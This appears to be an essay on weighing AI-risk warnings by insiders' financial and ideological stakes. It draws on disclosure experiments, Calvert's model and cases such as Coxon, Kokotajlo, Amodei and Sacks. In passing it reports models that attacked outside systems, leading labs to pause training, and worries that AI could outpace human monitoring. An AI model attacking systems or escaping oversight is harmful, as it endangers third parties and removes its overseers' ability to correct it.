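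Consulting a more neutral adviser alongside a biased insider can backfire by making the insider less truthful. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can hear from a well-informed but biased adviser, from a less informed adviser who shares the leader's aims, or from both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do better to drop the less informed adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. In such models, a second opinion can reduce how much each adviser sways the leader, so a lie is less likely to push the decision further than the adviser wants. If the bias grows further, the leader should replace the informed adviser. A legislator choosing between laboratory staff and outside academics faces a similar choice, although nobody can silence one side of a public debate to keep the other honest.

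### Does it help to know about the stake?

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows the size of the speaker's bias and corrects for it perfectly. Rules that make experts disclose their interests depend on real listeners being able to do something similar. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether they can, using jars of coins.

Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail. The participants, 147 Carnegie Mellon students, acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each of six jars closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value. They always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the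 estimator guessed too high. In one group, estimators read about this conflict of interest in a notice in large bold type. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average result | Adviser gains from accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
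| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Cain suggests that advisers may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Estimators moved further from the advice after disclosure, but not far enough to make up for the extra exaggeration.

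The design was flawed because people tend to underestimate the value of coins in a jar, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, although individual guesses were further off. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses near the university. The advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with a conflict suggested $236,137 on average when they didn't disclose it and $255,394 when they did. The team developed both explanations further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011).

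A later direct replication of the house-price study again found that disclosure made advisers more biased. It found little or no effect on how much recipients discounted the advice or how accurate they were. In the pooled results of the two studies, however, recipients earned less with disclosure than without it.

Other experiments have produced results more favorable to disclosure. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, studied investors who could punish their advisers, and argued that disclosure then reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that this experiment made lying unrealistically easy to catch. The advisers knew the range in which the true value lay, and once an investor chose to impose sanctions, the system punished any adviser who had gone outside that range.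 Outside the laboratory, people may mistake bad advice for bad luck. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are an extreme case, because an insider who privately puts the probability at 3 percent but publicly says 10 percent runs almost no risk of exposure.

Listeners can also find it hard to ignore a number they distrust. In an experiment that Cain ran with Don Moore, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. Before answering, they saw a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some also read that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Listeners might do better to write down their own estimate of the risk of extinction before hearing that an insider puts it above 10 percent.

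People can make the opposite mistake too. *Biased Advice* reports experimental evidence that disclosing a conflict of interest may hurt laypeople in most situations where the advice isn't actually biased. Access to an unbiased adviser mattered most. According to *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), disclosure can also lower people's trust in advice while making them feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. That pressure is probably weak for someone reading a post on X, but a senator meeting an executive in private may well feel it.

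### When the warning goes against the stake

An insider who profits from alarm has a reason to warn too readily, while one who profits from calm has a reason to keep quiet. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert published a model of how a rational decision maker uses imperfect advice. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the model to foreign policy and argues that when an adviser unexpectedly recommends against their own bias, a leader learns something about the dangers of a policy that a neutral adviser could not convey.

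This is because a biased adviser needs stronger evidence before speaking against the bias. In the example, we can divide the insiders who believe in the danger by the strength of their evidence, and assume that everyone who has enough evidence speaks. If the danger is real, 20 percent of insiders have strong evidence and 40 percent have moderate evidence. If there is no danger, 1 percent have evidence that looks strong and 9 percent have evidence that looks moderate. The totals are still 60 and 10 percent.

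A neutral insider warns on either kind of evidence, so the likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6, and the listener's estimate rises to 24 percent. An insider whose bonus depends on releasing the system warns only on strong evidence, so the ratio is 20/1, or 20, and the estimate rises to 51 percent. The stake raises trust in the warning, but it also means the listener learns almost nothing from the same insider's reassurance. If the neutral insider doesn't warn, the listener's estimate falls from 5 percent to 2.3 percent. If the insider with the bonus doesn't warn, it falls only to 4.1 percent.

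Calvert concluded that it can be rational to seek out advisers who share one's leanings. A mild warning from a neutral adviser may not sway an official who is inclined to approve an AI system, but a warning from an adviser who also wanted to approve it would be much harder to dismiss.

All this depends on knowing whether the speaker would gain or lose from being believed. Someone who warns against their employer's product while preparing to join a rival only appears to be speaking against their own interest. A warning is also less informative if being believed would raise the value of the speaker's shares but put their job at risk, unless the listener can tell which matters more to the speaker.

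Ordinary people seem to use Calvert's reasoning, at least when the interest is obvious. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people a newspaper interview in which either a criminal or a respected public official argued for tougher law enforcement or for more lenient treatment. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for leniency. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* recounts that he was very persuasive when he argued for toughness, and about as effective as the official. The experiment measured only persuasion, so it doesn't show whether people who argue against their interests are more often right.

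### Learning from people one doesn't trust

Calvert's reasoning helps only with speakers who go against their bias. In their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*, the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins asked more generally when people can learn from others. *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) sets out their model, in which a listener chooses between two options, such as voting for or against a bill. A speaker says that the bill is better or worse than the alternative, and may lie. If nothing else constrains the speaker, the listener can be persuaded only if they think it more likely than not that the two share interests, and think the speaker may know something useful.

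To see why the first condition holds, suppose the speaker knows for certain which of two options is better for the listener, and the listener has no idea. A speaker who shares the listener's interests tells the truth, and one with opposed interests lies. If c is the probability that their interests are shared, the statement is true with probability c, so believing it beats tossing a coin only if c is greater than 0.5.

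Outside forces can take the place of shared interests. One of them is verification. If there is a probability v that the listener will learn the truth before choosing, the message the listener ends up with is correct with probability

v + (1 − v) × c

If c is only 0.3, a 50% chance of verification raises this to 0.65, so a listener can learn even from a speaker whose interests are probably opposed to the listener's.

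Penalties for lying work in a similar way, since a speaker has no reason to lie if the penalty is larger than the gain. But as Guerrero points out, penalties must be tied to something observable. A court can punish someone for inventing a test result, but it has no comparable way to punish an inflated estimate of extinction risk.

Lupia and McCubbins also considered the effort a speaker must make to be heard. A speaker who makes that effort must care what the listener does. That is a reason to listen, but the listener's opponents may care as much as the listener's friends.

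They tested the theory by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser told them "heads" or "tails", and hidden die rolls determined whether the adviser knew the result and whether the adviser gained from correct or incorrect predictions. In some trials the adviser faced a penalty for lying or a chance that the statement would be checked. Lupia concluded that people can choose competently without detailed knowledge in a range of such settings. In a separate telephone experiment with 1,464 people, about four-fifths heard that one of two talk show hosts, Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending more on prisons, and the rest heard neither host's opinion. The host's influence depended on whether people thought he was knowledgeable and usually agreed with them. Ideology mattered only because it affected those perceptions.

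But people's perceptions can be wrong, so Lupia and McCubbins distinguish persuasion from reasoned choice, meaning the choice people would make if they knew more. A listener who wrongly thinks that a speaker shares their interests can be persuaded and choose badly. Knowing about a stake can improve the choice. In an exit poll on five competing proposals to reform insurance in California, Lupia compared well-informed voters with voters who knew few details but knew who had endorsed which proposal. The endorsements helped the less informed vote more like the well-informed. A voter who knows what insurers want has learned something about a proposal, even if they don't trust what the insurers say.

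Most real statements fall somewhere between cheap talk, where speakers can lie freely, and proof, where they can withhold information but can't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as two ends of a scale. Reports of hidden test results are closer to the proof end, and forecasts of extinction are close to cheap talk.

### Costly signals and their limit

When nobody can check a statement, a speaker can still support it with an action. The economist Michael Spence gave the classic analysis of such signals in 1973. In his example, employers can't see how able a job applicant is, but they can see a degree. If studying is easier for able people, a degree can be worth its cost to them and too expensive for everyone else. Employers can then infer ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful. The condition is

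cost to the sincere < gain from being believed < cost to the insincere

where, in the case of a warning, "sincere" replaces "able".

Giving up a salary costs sincere and insincere people the same amount of money, but they can get different things in return. Someone who fears a disaster may feel that a small chance of preventing it, or a clear conscience, makes up for the loss. Someone who only wants attention has to find the attention worth the money. The signal is weak if the loss is small for that person, as when someone gives up $1 million but keeps $50 million, or resigns with a better job waiting.

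Suppose insiders must now make such a sacrifice to give a warning. In the example, the share of believers who speak falls from 50 to 20 percent, and the share of non-believers who speak falls from 30 to 1 percent. The chance of a warning is now 0.124 if the danger is real and 0.029 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio rises from 1.3 to 4.3, so the listener's estimate reaches 18 percent instead of 6.5 percent.

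A larger sacrifice could bring the ratio closer to 6, but never above it. If only believers warn, the ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.1, whatever fraction of them speak. Proof of sincerity can't make a warning more reliable than the belief behind it. The ratio was higher for the reluctant insider with a bonus only because that insider's belief rested on stronger evidence.

Now suppose that insiders are prone to believe in the danger whatever the facts. They still have a 60 percent chance of believing in it if it is real, but a 30 percent chance if it isn't. Even if every warning is sincere, the chance of hearing one is 0.30 if the danger is real and 0.15 if it isn't. The ratio is only 2, so the estimate rises to 9.5 percent. In this example, the insiders' readiness to believe makes an honest warning less than half as informative as it would otherwise have been.

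### Convictions as stakes

Ideological stakes mostly distort people's judgment. A person whose friends, career and sense of purpose depend on a belief has reasons to notice the evidence for it and explain away the evidence against it, even if they only say what they think is true.

Financial interests can distort beliefs as well, so the contrast with money is only one of degree. Cain and Banker argue that most conflicts of interest cause unintentional bias, as when a doctor sincerely concludes that the more profitable treatment is also better. In *Behavioural economics*, a podcast from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Sah recalls that professional advisers in her experiments took offense at the idea that they might be biased. In the coin-jar experiment, advisers who gained from high guesses also gave higher private estimates than the others, even though they earned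 more if those estimates were accurate. But the difference was little more than a dollar and could have been due to chance.

Convictions can lead to dishonesty too. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the bias b need not come from greed. An insider who thinks the public is too complacent may exaggerate to alarm people more than the evidence alone would, believing this is for everyone's good.

Ideological stakes are also harder to see. A company's accounts may show who owns its shares, but no register records how much someone would lose by changing their mind. Medical researchers disagree about whether such interests should count as conflicts at all. Bauer and colleagues (2025) explain in *BMC Medical Ethics* that if non-financial interests lead researchers to publish biased findings, ignoring those interests can harm patients and public trust. But some people think the category is incoherent or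 doesn't call for the same response as money. They have a point, because anyone who has studied a question for years will have opinions about it, and that shouldn't be held against them. A more revealing question is what the speaker would lose if their opinion turned out to be wrong. Someone who would lose a movement's respect, or the main work of their life, has a stake in it. The same applies to people who have built their reputations on dismissing the danger.

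Sacrifice is a poor test for stakes of this kind. Followers of rival religions have died for doctrines that can't all be true, so people can make even the greatest sacrifice for a false belief. Giving up money can also earn a person admiration within a movement, which makes the sacrifice smaller than it looks. An employee who gives up shares to warn the public is less likely to be motivated by greed, but may be more likely to be motivated by strong conviction.

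Calvert's reasoning offers a better test, because convictions bias people in a particular direction just as financial interests do. Suppose that insiders who have long dismissed a danger have a 30 percent chance of coming to believe in it if it is real, and a 2 percent chance if it isn't. A sincere warning from one of them is then 15 times as likely if the danger is real, which raises a listener's estimate of the danger from 5 percent to 44 percent, even if the former skeptic gave up no money. However, the listener should also find out how many skeptics looked at the same evidence and were unmoved, and whether any worried insiders became less worried. Among a hundred such skeptics, about two will change their minds even if there is no danger, and those two are the most likely to appear in the news.

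## What do people on each side of the AI dispute stand to gain or lose?

Calvert's test works only if the listener knows which side a speaker's interests favor. Most people in the AI dispute have interests on both sides. A warning of extinction may impress investors, but it may also persuade a government to restrict the product, and the speaker can't be sure which effect will be larger.

### Stakes by group

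The table lists what each group could gain or lose if the public came to believe the warnings. Someone can have one of these incentives without acting on it.

| Group | Possible gains | Possible losses |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | Attention, investors, rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet | Customers, contracts, freedom to build, lawsuits over dangers they admitted |
| Current staff | More valuable shares if alarm attracts investors, bigger safety teams | Their jobs, and share value if governments restrict AI |
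| Former staff | Public standing, work at safety organizations | Unvested shares, future work in the industry |
| Safety organizations and their funders | Donations, influence | Credibility if the alarm looks false, value of any AI shares the funders own |
| Academics | Grants, readers, invitations to advise governments | Company funding and access, the respect of skeptical colleagues |
| Investors in AI companies | Higher prices if buyers take danger as a sign of power | Bans, delays, liability |
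| Companies that dismiss the warnings | Customers impressed by powerful AI | Sales, if governments limit chips or data centers |
| Officials who dismiss the warnings | Credit for acting, if they change course | Economic growth, a lead over China, support from the industry |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had a lot to gain and a lot to lose. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's man of the moment* that the share sale could make him a multibillionaire, "provided he doesn't scare everyone off first". Amodei has pledged to donate 80 percent of his wealth, which reduces his financial stake but doesn't remove it. A founder who made the same pledge with $10 billion in shares would still keep $2 billion.

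Outsiders can easily misjudge what a company's caution costs it. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology without restrictions, and lost government contracts. It also limited access to Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. But as Axios pointed out, it isn't clear that these decisions reduced the company's revenue overall. After the dispute with the military, the Claude app reached the top of the US app store charts.

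Current employees' statements are also hard to interpret because AI companies may hire people partly for their concern about safety. One applicant told Axios that an Anthropic interviewer had asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Another applicant wrote anonymously online that they had admitted this would make them unhappy, and that they thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Candidates for jobs at top AI companies sometimes pay thousands of dollars for coaching, so some can presumably learn what to say. If a company does select for concern about safety, many of its employees will voice that concern whatever its models are like, because they are pretending or because they were worried before they ever saw an unreleased model.

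Employees elsewhere may take a greater risk by objecting. CNN (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed a plan to allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell who is right, but her colleagues may have become more careful about objecting either way.

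Safety organizations depend heavily on a few donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz and another major donor to safety research, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, were among Anthropic's first investors in 2021, so people who pay for warnings about AI have also owned part of a company that builds it. If Anthropic's founders keep their pledges, some of their money may go to safety organizations, which would then benefit from a higher Anthropic share price. Researchers at these organizations also have a stake in the dispute, because one who decided that AI was safe might need to find another job.

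Academics own fewer shares in AI companies, but they compete for attention and grants. Those who study discrimination, job losses or energy use may lose both if the public becomes preoccupied with extinction. Journalists can have stakes too. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, opens *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) by disclosing that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

### The charge of marketing and regulatory capture

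Regulatory capture happens when a company gets the government to write or enforce rules for the company's benefit. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups.

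The charge is most persuasive when it doesn't require anyone to lie. A large company can afford lawyers, safety tests and government inspections more easily than a small one. If its leaders sincerely fear AI, they will ask for rules that also protect them from competition, and they will have little reason to notice that they benefit. Sincere warnings can also serve as marketing. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese account of a discussion among TechCrunch editors, reports that Kirsten Korosec made a version of Serazio's argument. She accepted that many of the researchers were really worried but suspected that investors would take each report of a misbehaving model as a sign of technical leadership.

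Critics could also point to the companies' actions at the time. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that both also released new flagship models and filed to sell shares within the same fortnight. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that OpenAI started training a model on August 28 that was significantly more powerful than any it had released. And someone who exaggerates a forecast of extinction is unlikely to be found out.

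Amodei answered Sacks in a public statement a week later. He said that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no business sense. He pointed out that SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

The exemption is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic wanted to use this law to crush small competitors. The point about customers is weaker. Startups that build products on Claude bring Anthropic revenue, but a company might still want to hold back startups that train rival models and could take that revenue away. Amodei has also called for the government to vet the most advanced systems before release, which could burden a fast-growing rival more than Anthropic but would also let officials block Anthropic's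 own models.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, says all these accusations are "clearly false". He argues that unaffiliated experts are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Alexander also has a stake, since he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of AI catastrophe. But anyone can check the records he uses to support his first two arguments.

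### Who warns, when, and what they say in private

Many companies that sell AI don't talk about extinction, which is evidence against the theory that AI companies do so mainly to sell products. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called fears of an AI overlord overhyped, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta once called them "more hysterical" than valid. The message may only help companies with the most advanced models, but then the marketing theory applies to just two or three companies, whose founders already had unusual views about AI.

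The regulatory capture argument has a similar problem. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter safety bill that the governor later vetoed. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it. Anthropic eventually said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. If big companies generally expected safety rules to protect them from competitors, more of them should have supported it.

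The timing also counts against the idea that companies invented the fear. AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that the concerns "go back decades" and that the story of a corporate stunt was "demonstrably false", according to openparliament.ca. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Evan Hubinger, for example, guessed in a 2022 talk that Newton quotes that if an AI thought it could kill us, "it just murders us". Claude didn't exist yet, and Hubinger was working at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

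Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Hubinger believes his warning. The chance of finding such an old statement might be 50 percent if he does, and 5 percent if he adopted the view to raise the value of his shares. Finding one then gives a likelihood ratio of 10, so the listener should be about 91 percent sure that Hubinger is sincere. However, he held the belief before he had seen any of Anthropic's unreleased models, so his time at the company can't have first convinced him. His higher standing there therefore adds less to the warning than it seems to, unless what he has seen since 2022 would have changed his mind if the danger were small.

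Sam Altman's record fits the marketing theory better. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In 2023 he said in an interview that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention extinction. By September 2026, with OpenAI preparing to sell shares, he was again among the leaders saying that AI was entering a frightening phase. He may have changed his mind each time as the technology developed, but one would expect the same changes from someone who talks about the danger only when it helps.

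The two theories differ most clearly about private conversations. If the warnings are marketing, insiders should be calmer in private than in public. Jacob Coxon reported that they are more worried in private. Amodei partly supported him in September, telling CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that the industry had "lied" about the risks for too long. Axios reporters, who had talked with dozens of people inside the companies for months, also found them "increasingly spooked". But none of this records what people said when they thought no outsider would hear, since employees know when they are talking to reporters.

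Court cases have produced a few better records. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public an email that Altman sent him in May 2015. Altman wrote that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and suggested that someone other than Google should develop it first. The email matches what he was saying publicly that year. But he was writing to a wealthy man who was known to fear AI and whose support he wanted, so even this private message may have been a sales pitch.

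The companies' decision to keep building doesn't settle the matter either. Samuel Marks attributed it to commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, which could be a sincere person's reasoning or an excuse. On September 13, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. paddo (2026) compared the two men's proposals in *I Agree With Jacob*. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, while Amodei had just written that pacing development "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The blogger's complaint that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing" is mostly fair, since an executive can endorse a warning without accepting its most demanding consequence. But both companies did pause some training that summer after their models attacked outside systems, which must have involved some sacrifice.

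If investors treat danger as a sign of power, alarm should raise a company's value. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on November 19, their first day of trading, 17 percent above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The alarm hadn't frightened investors away, but they had another reason to buy. Berkowitz reported that the company's annual revenue was on course to pass $100 billion, more than ten times the level of a year earlier. People inside the companies also worried about the effects of alarm. Axios described the laboratories as already "in full panic" over the public's dislike of AI and data centers before Coxon's post.

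These records make it very unlikely that the companies invented the fear of extinction to sell AI. They are much weaker evidence against the accusation that executives exploit a fear they already have. Alexander's "clearly false" is right about the first accusation but too strong for the second.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit papers

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance and resigned in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He later told the New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 percent.

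OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. He said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth, and the New York Times valued them at about $1.7 million.

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in Vox. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. He said he hadn't known the documents allowed it and was embarrassed that they did. Within days, the company released most former employees from the promise not to criticize it and said it would not cancel their shares, so Kokotajlo didn't lose the money after all.

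When he refused, he could see from the company's own documents that he could lose nearly everything he owned, and that expectation is what matters for judging his sincerity. Someone who cared only about money would have signed, and although someone who wanted a career as a public critic might have refused because signing would have ruled it out, $1.7 million was a high price for that career. His refusal is strong evidence that he thought it was important to be free to speak.

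His sacrifice is much weaker evidence for his 70 percent estimate. Kokotajlo had studied and written about AI's dangers for years before joining OpenAI, so he may have arrived with much of that belief, and someone whose estimate was 10 or 95 percent could have made the same sacrifice. Since leaving, he has also written *AI 2027* with Alexander and others, and he now leads a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts, so his reputation depends partly on those forecasts.

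But outsiders could check the exit documents, which proved that OpenAI had put financial pressure on former employees to keep quiet, whatever the true risk of extinction. Before May 2024, a reader might have thought that more former employees would have spoken out if OpenAI were being reckless. The documents made their silence much less reassuring.

### Jacob Coxon's four months at Anthropic

Coxon spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and that employees receive their first shares after six. (paddo cites a Daily Caller report that he joined in July, which would make his time there even shorter.) By leaving before then, he gave up all his Anthropic shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

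That statement is convincing, though limited. By the dates he gave, his first shares would have vested in early November, about two weeks before Anthropic's stock began trading. If he had wanted to profit from alarm about Anthropic, he could have waited until then to post the same warning. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticized his post as vague but credited him for not waiting, which she said protected him from the charge that he stood to make millions from the share sale while telling others to stop.

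However, Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which was also preparing a sale, reportedly at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. His post attacked both companies. It may have made his shares more valuable if warnings advertise AI, as critics say, but the shares could lose much of their value if the post leads to a ban on improving models. He therefore still has a financial interest in the industry, though it is unclear whether his warning helps or hurts it.

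He could have wanted publicity as well as money. Skeptics found that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, and that three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. paddo considered this an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees when to publish it. A listener can learn very little about his motives from this, because a sincere person and a publicity seeker would both want a large audience. Critics also claimed to have found links to funding for safety-advocacy fellowships. paddo called these claims less well supported, but said that nobody had answered them.

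Some of what Coxon said is more credible because it didn't help his case. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he thought its staff could be excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this fear helped them justify pressing ahead. Someone willing to invent things for attention would probably have made a more dramatic accusation, such as claiming to have seen misconduct.

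His sacrifice barely changes how likely his forecast is to be right. He knew a lot about how companies train models, but his job was not to study whether they could control those models, and his prediction depended on what future systems would do. His warning that companies under pressure would start to cut corners could be correct, but four months without seeing Anthropic do so is, if anything, slight evidence against it.

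### The colleagues who agreed, and Nathan Lambert's objection

Hubinger and Marks strengthened Coxon's account of what people at Anthropic believed. Hubinger wrote that the company was "trying its best" but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Nolan reports that Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity and described existing techniques as "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

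Parts of these posts went against the company's interests. Saying that the company has no plan for controlling its future products is unlikely to reassure business customers, and a lawyer could quote the sentence in court. The claim that the company is "trying its best" deserves little weight, because one would expect an employee to say it. Posting was probably less risky than it looked to outsiders, because more than a thousand AI employees had already signed a letter about slowing development in July. Within five days, the chief executive had also agreed with Coxon. An Anthropic employee who publicly called the danger absurd might have been in a more awkward position.

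Nathan Lambert, who researches language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, made a more useful criticism than the charge of marketing. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), he accepted that Coxon was acting "genuinely and with good intentions" and that a substantial group of lab employees held similar views, but he thought they were wrong. In his experience, people at the labs, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that would distort anyone's understanding of technical progress.

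Lambert also disputed a central step in the argument, that AI systems will do more and more of the work of building better AI systems until progress becomes too fast for people to monitor. Many insiders expect this "recursive self-improvement", but Lambert expects "lossy self-improvement". He thinks AI will speed up research, but that people will still have to allocate resources and run organizations, and that models that are superhuman at mathematics will still lack intuition and creativity. He considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes seriously the risk that AI will help people attack infrastructure or use biological weapons.

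Lambert admitted that many of these researchers had bet on AI early and had forecast its abilities better than he had. Their record is a reason to take their predictions about the next models seriously. But he argues that people who have been right repeatedly can still be wrong about what comes next, and may find that harder to imagine than others do. Lambert has a stake too, because he has long championed openly released models, which strict safety rules could make harder to publish. That stake doesn't make his argument about bottlenecks wrong, just as owning OpenAI shares doesn't make Coxon wrong.

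### People who dismiss the danger

People who call the warnings exaggerated should face the same questions. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use. In 2023 he told the New Yorker that he had never worried about AI, and compared it to a microwave oven. Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that the way to stop the race was to keep companies from getting access to "giant piles of chips". If governments took that advice, Nvidia would lose a great deal of business. Huang may be sincere, but a listener should expect someone in his position to be calm whether or not there is a danger.

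Some dismissals also predate the current boom. Zuckerberg made his remark about hysteria in 2016, and Bezos dismissed the AI overlord in 2018. That counts in favor of their sincerity, as Hubinger's old talk does for his, although both men already ran companies investing heavily in AI. The journalist Cade Metz reports in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a private dinner in 2014 and tried to get him to tone down his warnings, partly because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook were endangering the world. Zuckerberg seems to have thought the fears were wrong, but he also had a commercial reason to want less talk about them.

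Government officials also have their own reasons for taking sides. Four days before Coxon's post, President Trump dismissed questions about safety and talked about beating China, saying, "Whoever wins with AI wins." The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his administration had just persuaded the G20 countries to endorse guidelines for lighter regulation. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected the September warning. The Pentagon had earlier fallen out with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. Sacks was a technology investor before he entered government. In November 2025, the New York Times reported that he still held hundreds of technology investments, many in companies connected with AI. He denied having a conflict of interest.

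Academic skeptics can have stakes too. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has long argued that today's language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta to start a company that is developing a different approach, and the company will look like a mistake if language models reach that level first. Gary Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticizing the same models.

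By Calvert's reasoning, listeners learn little from reassurance by people who profit from calm, and more when those people admit risk. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called himself an optimist on a podcast in 2025 but said that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", Axios reported. If critics dismiss that admission as marketing, as well as executives' reassurances, then nothing an executive says could count against their theory.

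### Effective altruism and faith in progress

Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them concluded years ago that preventing an AI catastrophe should be a priority, and the movement's donors have paid for much of the research on it. In September 2026, a memo circulating at the White House portrayed Amodei as the movement's poster child. Anthropic has said that he doesn't identify as an effective altruist but is sympathetic to some of the movement's ideas.

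The connection matters, but it is easy to overrate. A researcher who found friends and a job through the movement has an ideological stake in the danger being real, and such people are also more likely to seek work at an AI laboratory with a reputation for safety. Agreement among many of them is therefore weaker evidence than it may appear. But the movement can't explain everyone's concern. Hinton spent decades as an academic before working at Google, and Lichtenberg notes that he left the company in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, according to Alexander.

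Commitment to rapid technological progress can bias people just as strongly. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. This view suits his financial interests, but many people without AI investments share it, and it rests on a serious moral argument. If AI would bring a cure for cancer five years sooner, delaying AI by five years would lead to millions of preventable deaths.

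An insider who fears public complacency may round a risk estimate up, while someone who thinks patients will die waiting for new medicines may round it down. Both sides also pay for political influence. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports safety rules.

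## What does the tobacco industry show about insiders and documents?

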